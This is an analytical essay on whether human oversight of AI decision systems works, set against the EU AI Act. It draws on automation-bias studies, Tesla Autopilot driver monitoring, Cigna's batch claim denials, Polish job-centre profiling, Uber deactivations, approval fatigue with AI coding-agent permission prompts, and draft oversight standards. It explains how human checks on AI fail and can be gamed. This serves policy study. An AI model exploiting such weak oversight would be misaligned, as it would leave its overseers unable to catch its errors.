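Mishra and colleagues imposed this 20-second minimum on everyone in the car experiment, and participants still accepted about 60% of the wrong advice. Because there was no group without the delay, the experiment cannot show whether it helped, but it does show that people can look at a case for 20 seconds and still miss the error. The software also cannot detect whether the recruiter spends the wait reading the CV or answering a message.

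### Training on examples of failure

People may take a system's fallibility more seriously once they have seen it fail. Kupfer and colleagues summarise older experiments in which participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid make errors during training relied on it less afterwards. In an older flight simulation, people taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than a control group.

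People can rely less on a system without getting better at detecting its errors. Vicente and Matute note that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use AI at all. General instruction also doesn't guarantee good results, as the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial showed.

Training people to spot a specific failure seems more promising. A recruiter who has seen ten CVs in which the system mistook a foreign job for an employment gap knows to check for that mistake in the next one. Such training should help recruiters catch this error, though probably not others, and someone has to discover the failure before anyone can teach it.

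Kupfer and colleagues suggest that companies regularly remind people that the system can fail, because automation bias tends to grow when a system has worked without error for a long time. Like AESIA, they also propose deliberate errors, which the system would point out to people who miss them. A vendor could supply that function if it also stops the deliberate false rejections from reaching applicants.

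### Software that checks the overseer's attention

All these remedies assume that the reviewer is at least looking at the case. Some software checks this directly, and the best-known example is in cars. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver has to stay attentive and take over when necessary. AgriNews (2023) reports that Autopilot's monitoring system checked whether the driver's hands were on the steering wheel, and that some drivers found it easy to fool.

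The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first investigated Tesla's Autopilot after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, but closed the case without seeking a recall. It opened a new investigation in August 2021 and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of about two million vehicles, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

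The remedy was a software update. According to Tesla's description, quoted by the trade website Teslarati, the update includes suspending drivers from Autosteer, the steering function, if they repeatedly fail to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility".

Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes and the results of preliminary tests on updated cars. It also cites Tesla's statement that owners must opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers can easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that in one test, the regulator covered the camera and found no difference in when driver warnings began between cars with and without the update.

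NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that by January 2026 Tesla had installed the remedy in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%. That figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to its inquiry. In September 2026 a Democratic member of Congress was still urging it to act on misuse of Autopilot and Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

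A sensor in the steering wheel detects the driver's hands, and a camera can detect where the driver's face is pointing, but neither detects whether the driver has understood that the truck ahead is crossing the road. The equivalent measures in an office are the time a recruiter spends on a case, the pages they open and their clicks.

These measures are still somewhat useful. In the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who spent more time on the applicants' details and opened more of those pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. But the warned group opened more pages without choosing better. An employer can therefore treat very low activity as a reason to investigate, but not high activity as proof that the recruiter is catching errors. Once recruiters know that the employer counts pages, some may open them without reading, as some drivers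 fooled the sensor in the wheel.

### What a buyer can know without a test

When reviewers can make a decision from the documents alone, asking for their judgement before showing them the software's score has the best recent support. Explanations are useful when they point to a fact that the reviewer can check in seconds, such as a date in a CV. Stating the error rate is easy and helped in a simple visual task. A buyer can look for all of these in a demonstration, for instance by checking whether the package hides the score until the reviewer has answered, or whether each reason links to a line in the CV.

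A demonstration cannot show how much explanations, warnings or training would help the buyer's own staff. The people in these experiments were mostly students, trainees and paid online volunteers, who did unfamiliar tasks for about an hour at most and had no vacancy to fill. A vendor's trial at another company is weaker evidence than a result from similar people, and even that result may not hold. Vicente and Matute used the same warning twice, in almost the same task, and it cut errors by about 13 percentage points the first time and three the second.

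Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after an update to the AI system or a change of staff. To find out whether a feature works, an employer would have to give its recruiters cases with known answers, some with the feature and some without, and count the errors they catch and the good recommendations they reject.

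## Time, authority and incentives at work

A recruiter who does well in such a test may still miss errors at work. The employer decides how many cases the recruiter gets each day, whether anyone acts on an override, and who gets a bonus.

*How Context Matters*, a study of Polish job centres, notes that earlier research focused on the mental limits that make people rely too much on automated systems. It identifies four other influences on frontline overseers: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. A software vendor directly supplies only the technology.

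### 72 seconds a case

Suppose the employer gives one recruiter 400 of the screening system's recommendations to review a day. An eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each case, or 65 if breaks and meetings take 45 minutes. At two minutes a CV, reading all 400 would take 13 hours and 20 minutes.

The recruiter has to save time, and could do so by spending two minutes on each CV that looks doubtful and 20 seconds on each of the others. That allows 208 proper readings and 192 glances. The applicant who worked in Toronto could easily get only a glance, because "employment gap: 36 months" looks like an ordinary reason for rejection.

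Overriding a recommendation takes longer than accepting it. Suppose 40 of the 400 recommendations are wrong, and each override takes three extra minutes because the recruiter has to write a reason and tell the hiring manager. Correcting all 40 takes two hours, which cuts the review time for each case from 72 seconds to 54. A colleague who accepts every recommendation loses no time. If the employer ranks recruiters by cases closed, that colleague ranks higher, even though nobody was told to approve CVs unread.

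Penalties for disagreeing with the AI can be just as indirect. The hiring manager notices when a recruiter overrides a rejection and the applicant interviews badly, but never hears about a good applicant whose rejection the recruiter wrongly confirmed. A recruiter who wants to avoid trouble will therefore confirm rejections, unless the employer also looks for the good applicants it lost.

### Batch denials at Cigna

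The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to process claims. A reporter who investigated the system said in an interview on OPB that it automatically approves some claims if the diagnosis matches the treatment on a list. According to a lawsuit summarised by Healthcare Dive, PXDX also denied claims and sent them to doctors, who approved the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

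According to HealthLeaders, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna denied 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, after reviewing each for an average of 1.2 seconds. That adds up to 100 hours of review, compared with 6,000 hours at the recruiter's pace of 72 seconds each.

Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) adds the allegation that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in one month. That would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds a claim, but 1,200 hours at 72 seconds, which is more than there are in a month. If the doctors signed off on whole batches at once, even 1.2 seconds overstates the attention each claim received.

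When ProPublica asked whether PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna called that description "incorrect" and repeatedly declined to give details. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the company used the system to reject claims quickly. In a statement read out in the OPB interview, Cigna said that automation speeds up payment and gives medical directors time for more complex reviews. It added that a denial should not cost patients extra if they use in-network providers. Automation may well speed up payment, but that concerns approvals and does not explain how doctors reviewed the denials.

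Two Cigna members, one denied a claim for an ultrasound and the other for a vitamin D test, sued the company in federal court in California in July 2023. They allege that Cigna handed its duty to evaluate claims to PXDX and misled its Californian customers about doing so. A US House committee and several regulators were already investigating. The complaint relies on ProPublica's reporting, so it does not independently confirm that reporting.

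If the allegations are right, better explanations on the screen would not have helped, because the doctors did not open the files. A vendor could have refused to build a function for approving denials in batches, but an insurer that wanted one could have chosen another vendor or, like many large companies, written its own software.

### Job seekers in Poland

In 2014 Poland's job centres began to use a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles". *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how it scored answers to 24 questions. The program took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen after an interview. About a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile, for people with the lowest supposed "employment potential". Most of them received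 no offer of support, and they had no right to appeal.

Counsellors could change the computed profile, and 49.3% of them did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all profiles. To change one, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. The ministry could check those changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give this as one reason why counsellors seldom used the option.

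Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

The 0.58% override rate alone is not enough to work out how many errors the counsellors missed. If the program was wrong about one person in 200, they could have corrected every mistake. If it was wrong about one in 20, there were 50 wrong profiles in every 1,000, and the counsellors changed only about six, so they corrected at most 12% of the errors.

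The figure also leaves out the influence counsellors had before the program calculated anything. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for some homeless people. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score. The counsellors were still using their own judgment, but in ways the software did not record as changes. If an employer makes overrides laborious, recruiters could likewise quietly edit an applicant's data until they get the score they want.

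Extra steps do not always stop people from overruling software. Call workers in Allegheny County, for example, dropped "mandatory" investigations. Their job differs from the Polish counsellors' in many ways, but the county had also stressed discretion, whereas the Polish software warned counsellors each time that it was recording them.

Poland used the program until 2019 and withdrew it after a ruling by its Constitutional Tribunal (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). Campaigners and a human rights watchdog had also criticised it for problems including discrimination and lack of transparency, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Letting counsellors change profiles had not resolved these objections.

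### Two reviewers at Uber

Uber deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud, which cut off their income from the app. The drivers argued that software had made the decision alone, contrary to Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that a specialised team had investigated each signal from its software, and that two employees had to agree before an account was deactivated. On paper, this procedure was stricter than giving one recruiter an override button. The Amsterdam District Court accepted it as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

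On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view, holding that Uber had based its decisions about three of the drivers solely on automated processing. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, another law firm's summary, explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the result. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Uber's internal rules required its risk team in Kraków to examine facts beyond the software's signal, but the court wanted to know what the team had done in these cases. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

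The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had held a personal interview with them before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

The court did not have to decide whether the reviewers were accurate. They may have investigated the three drivers carefully even though Uber could not prove it. An interview creates evidence of human involvement, and it can also give the reviewer information that the software lacks. The recruiter could ask the applicant about the supposed gap in a short phone call, but 72 seconds does not leave time for one.

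The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the drivers. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not done so for two of the drivers and put the penalties at €584,000. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case, says Uber had only sent more information about the human review.

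A separate case concerns deactivations with no human review. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. According to a report carried by Euronext, Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations.

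### Approval fatigue

People can also stop paying attention even when nobody is hurrying them. AI agents that write software or manage files often ask the user for permission before running a command or making a change. After approving many harmless requests, users start to approve new ones without reading them, which developers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. It published the figure when it introduced a mode in which an AI classifier decides many of these requests instead, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of human approval.

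Like the Polish override rate, the 93% figure proves nothing by itself, because it does not show how many of the approved requests were harmful.

Fatigue is likely where harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A user who reads every request for ten seconds spends almost three hours, spread over ten working days, to catch one harmful request. Most people will stop reading every request long before that, for the same reason that reviewers become reluctant to reject anything when a system is nearly always right.

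Software can help by prompting users for approval less often. It might let an agent read files freely and require approval only before it deletes something or sends data outside the company. Users then have a reason to read each prompt, because it signals an unusual action. Someone still has to decide which types of action need approval, and mistakenly leaving one out removes human review from every action of that type.

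### Two flaws in 41 policies

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that rules on human oversight can work as legislators intend. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

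Green first finds that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Green cites field evidence as well as the experiments on automation bias. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges departed from the advice of risk-assessment tools, they often did so to detain defendants whom the tools would have released, and their departures more often disadvantaged Black defendants.

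Part of the problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

The second finding follows from the first. If oversight does not work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and so helps an agency keep using it. Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because a score that is not allowed to change a sentence cannot improve one. Green argues that an agency should repair or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides.

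The first finding is well supported for people who have little time and no more information than the system, but it is too strong as a claim about everyone. Green acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores, and says that how far better training and design could improve oversight is an open empirical question. The second finding is an argument illustrated with cases. Green did not measure whether agencies with an oversight rule adopt worse algorithms than those without one, although the Polish program fits the pattern.

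### Blame for the nearest person

Oversight rules also affect who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human operator closest to the failure, even if they had little control over it. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its builders.

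Green describes a case of this kind in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concedes that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy a system with that error rate.

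An oversight package can make it easier to blame the recruiter. If it records that the recruiter pressed "accept" on a wrong rejection, the log shows the recruiter's name beside the error but not the name of the manager who set the quota of 400. A vendor could add the day's caseload to each entry, so that an investigator could at least see that the recruiter had 72 seconds per case.

Article 26 of the AI Act places the duty on the employer, not the recruiter, but the Act does not stop the employer from disciplining the recruiter after a complaint. An overseer who expects that has a good reason to ask in writing for a smaller caseload.

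### Staff, authority and room to disagree

A defender of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from decisions managers could change. Cigna could have given its doctors fewer claims, and the Polish ministry could have paid for more counsellors or required no more explanation for changing a profile than for accepting one. Legislators can demand such conditions. Article 26 already requires that human overseers have authority and support, and the Dutch regulator's 2025 draft guidance specifies that reviewers need real authority to overrule a system, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

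Reading the 400 CVs in the recruiter's queue takes 800 minutes a day, and writing up 40 overrides takes another 120, for a total of 920. Two full-time recruiters have 960 minutes between them, so the employer has to pay a second recruiter. That leaves only 40 spare minutes a day, so the employer would also have to pay a third if either of them is to have a proper lunch break.

This reply is convincing about overseers who had no time or feared the consequences of disagreeing. It only partly answers Green's first finding, because extra staff may help little unless they use the time to learn something new, as Uber did with its fourth driver.

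If staff still read every CV carefully, the screening system saves little work and is worth its price only if it leads to better decisions. An employer that bought it to save work will be tempted to cut the reading time again.

### What a setting can enforce

Software can impose some of these conditions on the recruiter, but each of them depends on something that only management can grant.

| Condition | What software can enforce | What only management can grant |
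|---|---|---|
| Time | A minimum review time and a daily limit on cases for each reviewer | Enough reviewers to clear the queue at that pace |
| Authority | No letter goes out before the review is complete | A rule that hiring managers act on overrides |
| Freedom to disagree | The same amount of writing for "accept" and "override" | Appraisals and bonuses that do not punish overrides or slow work |
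| Competence | Routing of difficult cases to reviewers with the right training | The training, and people with the right experience |
| Further information | A button that pauses a case until the applicant has replied | Permission and time to contact applicants |

Routing is probably the most useful of these functions. A package could send every CV that lists foreign employers to a recruiter who knows those countries, and send a disputed case to a second person who cannot see the first verdict. If the hiring company has no such recruiter, the CV waits in the queue or goes to someone who doesn't know those countries.

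A minimum review time shows how the two columns depend on each other. If the package enforces a minimum of two minutes per case, one recruiter finishes 240 of the day's 400 cases and leaves 160. After five days, 800 applicants are waiting. The employer can hire a second recruiter, use the screening system for fewer vacancies, or ask its administrator to lower the minimum to 20 seconds. The vendor could require two signatures for that change, but both signatories would work for the employer.

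## How compliance is checked before a system is sold

Before selling a screening system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight. For hiring systems, the provider carries out this assessment itself and needs no outside approval. The employer sets caseloads and review times after buying the system.

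### The screening company's steps

The company starts with the risks. Article 9 of the Act requires it to identify and reduce them, and to test the measures it takes. If it finds that its system mistakes some jobs abroad for employment gaps, it could retrain the model to remove most of these errors and rely on the customer's recruiter to catch the rest. The recruiter then becomes one of the company's safeguards, so the company ought to know how well the recruiter catches these errors. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) on the standards it expected for the Act, takes this view. It says providers should demonstrate through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their measures against risk are effective.

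The screening company would next prepare the technical documentation. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, starting with a general description of the system. The documentation must also assess the oversight measures and the technical features that support them, as the German technology association VDE explains in *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). The company would describe its override button, the reasons its software displays and its instruction that a recruiter review every rejection, and explain why it considers these sufficient. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, an option that the European Union's 2026 amendment extended to some slightly larger companies.

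The company also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for how it designs, tests, documents and monitors its products. A small company can have simpler procedures than a large one, as long as they are rigorous enough for the product to comply.

The company then carries out the assessment itself, a procedure called internal control. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* lists three checks:

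1. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. It verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The annex does not mention a trial with recruiters. A company that takes Articles 9 and 14 seriously may run one anyway and include the results in its documentation, but another could pass all three checks with just a reasoned argument that its interface allows effective oversight.

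If the provider is satisfied that its system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. It also adds the CE marking, which is also found on toys and kettles and can be digital for software. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A hiring system has no such number, so the marking shows the employer only that the provider has declared its own system compliant.

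Finally, the company registers itself and the system in an EU database, with details such as the system's purpose and instructions for use. A company that considers its system exempt under Article 6(3) must register too, although the 2026 amendment reduced the information it has to enter. Before the sale, it must also document why it considers the system exempt, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation.

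The company has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only existing customers will use the new version. For systems that keep learning after the sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A monthly adjustment described in the original documentation would need no new assessment, but adding a function that scores video interviews probably would need one.

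### Which systems need an outside assessor

A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Whether a provider needs one depends on what the system is for and, for biometric systems, on whether the provider has followed harmonised standards. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the European Union's 2026 changes.

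| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring and border control | The provider |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law |

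Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. If neither common specifications nor harmonised standards cover the requirements for high-risk systems by December 2027, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions.

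A company that sells AI for reading mammograms would normally be assessed by a notified body for medical devices, which would check the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. Since the 2026 amendment, this assessment also covers the provider's quality management system. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

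The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other Annex III uses without a new act of Parliament and the Council. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough staff and resources. It may have little information on the first question, because providers don't have to report how many errors overseers catch.

### What an assessor sees of human oversight

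Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines both the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation. It can have full access to the training and test data where relevant, and it can demand more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons, and returns for periodic audits.

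The provider must admit the notified body to the premises where it designs, develops and tests the system, but the annex does not mention customers' premises. An assessor of the screening system could press "override" and check that this stops the rejection letter, see whether each reason links to a line in the CV, and ask for a trial in which recruiters look for planted errors. But because the assessment takes place before the first sale, the assessor couldn't see whether an employer gives its recruiter 400 cases a day or whether its hiring managers ignore overrides.

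Partly because the check happens before the sale, the system is tested with people who are not its eventual overseers. An outside body could insist on a better trial than the provider would run, but it could not remove this limitation.

Providers can involve some of those people earlier. Under the European Union's amended text, a provider may test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before sale, in partnership with future deployers. Member states must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new AI systems, by 2 August 2027. A screening company could use either route to watch ten recruiters at a customer's office for a month. The results would be good evidence about the interface and those ten recruiters, but weaker evidence about an employer with a smaller staff that became a customer later.

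The assessment covers an oversight package only if the screening company builds it into its system. If the employer buys the package separately, the screening system's CE marking does not cover it, and the package needs its own conformity assessment under the Act only if it is itself a high-risk AI system. A separate vendor's promise to "meet Article 14" is therefore an advertising claim, and there is no official procedure for certifying that an ordinary approval queue does so.

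### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Article 14 does not specify how the screening company should test an override button or how much automation bias is too much. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. Companies don't have to follow them, but a provider that complies with a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity once the reference to that standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the subject, an authority then has to prove that the system does not comply.

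The Commission requests the standards, and JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts them. National standards bodies collect comments in a public enquiry. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

One standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed this process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard published in support of the AI Act. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

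EN 18286 helps the screening company comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith described this as the standard's purpose in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written while the standard was still a draft. EN 18286 doesn't create a presumption that recruiters can oversee the product effectively.

The word "effectiveness" also has a different meaning in quality management. The October 2025 draft, which CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reproduces in part, defines it as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. If a company plans to train 50 people and does so, its training counts as effective. Meeting this definition would be evidence about oversight only if the company's planned results included one such as "recruiters catch 80% of planted errors".

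The standards for the product itself are less advanced. Drafts on risk management and logging went to public enquiry in 2026, as the May editions of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) show. The logging draft was once meant to cover transparency and human oversight too, so many guides still refer to it, but oversight now has its own draft.

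### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft is called prEN 18229-3, and the "pr" means the standard isn't final. The British standards body, BSI, published its copy for comment on 30 July 2026, according to its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Germany's body, DIN, followed on 7 August and took comments until 7 October. As of early December, the outcome of the enquiry doesn't appear to be public.

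DIN sells the draft from €105.20 but shows the table of contents free of charge in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The headings cover several problems that buyers of oversight software also face:

- "Reaction timeframe" and "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention"
- "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments"
- "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias"
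- Separate functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and to bring the system to a safe state
- Measures that the deployer has to carry out, including "Limitations on residual risk"

The heading on testing is the most important of these for effective oversight. If the clause requires providers to measure automation bias, it would support Laux and Ruschemeier's view that raising awareness is not enough. The contents page doesn't show whether the test involves real overseers, what counts as a pass, or whether a provider that fails has to change anything. The clause is short, since the next clause, on interpreting outputs, begins on the same page. By comparison, the requirements for remote biometric identification run from page 24 to page 26.

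The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these obviously covers the example, in which a recruiter approves each recommendation before it takes effect. The full text may cover such approval under another heading, since it provides for blocking unreviewed biometric matches.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so employers that buy a screening system are not its main audience. The clauses on overload might require the screening company to state how many cases a recruiter can handle, but the employer would still decide how many to assign. If the company's instructions included a figure, an employer that exceeded it would be in a weaker position, because Article 26 requires deployers to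 follow the instructions.

The enquiry may not change the first edition much. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up key AI standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). If national bodies support a draft at the enquiry stage, the organisations can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they do this with the oversight draft, someone who objected in September that the test for automation bias was too weak might have to wait for the second edition. CEN and CENELEC call the measures temporary and point out that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

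### Two international documents that are easy to confuse with it

Vendors may also refer to documents from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. One of these, ISO/IEC 42105, concerns human oversight. It was still a draft when a 12-week ballot began on 24 November 2025, and its stated scope is to provide guidance to all types of organisation (ISO/IEC, 2025). The JRC notes that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity, though a provider might still find good ideas in this one.

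The other, ISO/IEC 42001, describes a management system for AI. Certification bodies can audit a company against it and issue a certificate, which impresses buyers. The certificate covers how the company manages AI in general, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether a recruiter using a particular product notices its errors.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not replace EN 18286. The European Commission requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. According to the JRC, the underlying difference is that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. An employer with 300 applicants might regard wrongly rejecting one of them as a minor loss, but it could be a serious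 loss for that applicant.

Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 needn't start again, since the draft of EN 18286 has an annex that maps its clauses to those of the older standard.

### What the Spanish supervisor asks for

While the European standard is unfinished, national guides give some idea of what an authority might want to see. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has a non-binding guide from December 2025 that came out of the country's pilot sandbox. The agency planned to update it after the 2026 amendment.

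The guide lists 32 items of documentation on human oversight. The provider writes 20, the deployer writes 11, and they share one, on biometric identification. Sixteen items form pairs, in which the deployer states what it needs from the system on a subject such as risk management, logging or accuracy, and the provider supplies manuals explaining how the system meets that need. Eight more are manuals for the interface through which the deployer monitors the system. The rest include a description of how to interrupt the system and a document in which the deployer explains whether a person approves each output or reviews it later.

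The guide gives the deployer a larger role than the conformity assessment does. The deployer is supposed to run acceptance tests before using the system and to set up a team that includes business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors. Everyone who works with the system should receive training and then be evaluated on what they learned.

AESIA also wants deployers to use the "forced error" mode before the system goes live. In one of its examples, an official decides how much aid to give families in need. The system deliberately proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to mark it as wrong and enter the right one. The people who will do the job thus carry out a small empirical test of oversight.

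Yet the only one of the 32 listed items devoted to this mode is the provider's manual explaining it. The deployer's governance document should cover the evaluation of training, but no item is a record of how many deliberate errors the staff caught, so a company could submit a complete file without any detection rates. Compliance software could save time by drafting many of these documents from templates, but the detection rates could still be missing.

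### Checklists, trials and who pays for them

Most of AESIA's list resembles the checklists that Langer and colleagues contrast with trials of actual oversight. For example, an auditor can tick off an item on awareness of automation bias in a minute by checking an attendance sheet.

Making a checklist longer doesn't by itself make it reliable. Langer and colleagues point out that the possible items are endless, from the skills an overseer needs to the maximum length of a shift. Each added item takes up every company's time, even if it doesn't matter to that company's product.

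Trials cost more because they need participants and people who know how to run studies. If the screening company pays 40 recruiters €40 an hour for four hours, the participants cost €6,400. A psychologist who needs 15 days at €600 a day to design the trial and analyse the results adds €9,000. The total of €15,400 is about 1.5% of annual turnover for a company that turns over €1 million, and about 0.0015% for one that turns over €1 billion. The company might have to pay for another trial after a major update, and it may need more than one study to find out which of several designs works best.

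This looks unfair to small providers, but vague requirements can also harm them. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about what complies is hardest on small businesses without a compliance department, and may discourage them from using AI at all. Without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could also count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible. This presumably favours large companies, which can spend more on preparing such explanations.

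A trial's result depends on who takes part and under what conditions. One provider could test its product with veteran recruiters, give them plenty of time and report a high detection rate that its customers will never match. Another might test with ordinary users under realistic pressure and report a lower rate as a result. Comparing the two products fairly would require the same kind of participants, cases and time limits.

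The right test also depends on the overseer's work. Langer and colleagues mention that someone monitoring autonomous vehicles needs to stay alert for hours, while overseers in hiring and lending may need training in moral reasoning. A single pass mark for all high-risk systems would therefore make little sense.

They suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding a trial when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it could miss the cases that matter most. If an employer's recruiter has a certificate and a stop button but habitually approves everything, the checklist would still give a clear result, and no trial would follow. Whether a trial is needed depends more on how much harm would follow if the overseer failed, and on whether the provider is relying on the overseer to prevent that harm.

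### For and against self-assessment

The practical case for letting providers assess their own hiring systems is strong. Providers know the product, can start at once, and don't have to pay or wait for an outside body. If the Act required a notified body to assess every system in Annex III, thousands of documents might wait for review while employers kept using older systems that the high-risk rules don't yet cover.

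Outside assessors may be scarce. The European Union cited delays in setting up national conformity assessment as one reason for amending the Act. Bodies that already assess regulated products may check high-risk AI in those products for a transitional period, if the authorities have assessed certain qualifications. These bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act. A body that is good at testing lifts or pacemakers may not employ anyone who can design a study of automation bias.

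An outside assessor might add less than hoped to checks of human oversight because, like the provider, it would examine the system without the deployer's staff. A market surveillance authority can still inspect a self-assessed system after sale, and the provider risks a fine if its declaration turns out to be wrong.

However, the company that decides whether the screening system is ready also wants to sell it. Even honest employees may give a questionable feature the benefit of the doubt. If an outside body could demand a further trial, the company would at least have to convince it that the system was ready. Inspections after sale come too late for applicants the system has already rejected, few of whom will ever learn why.

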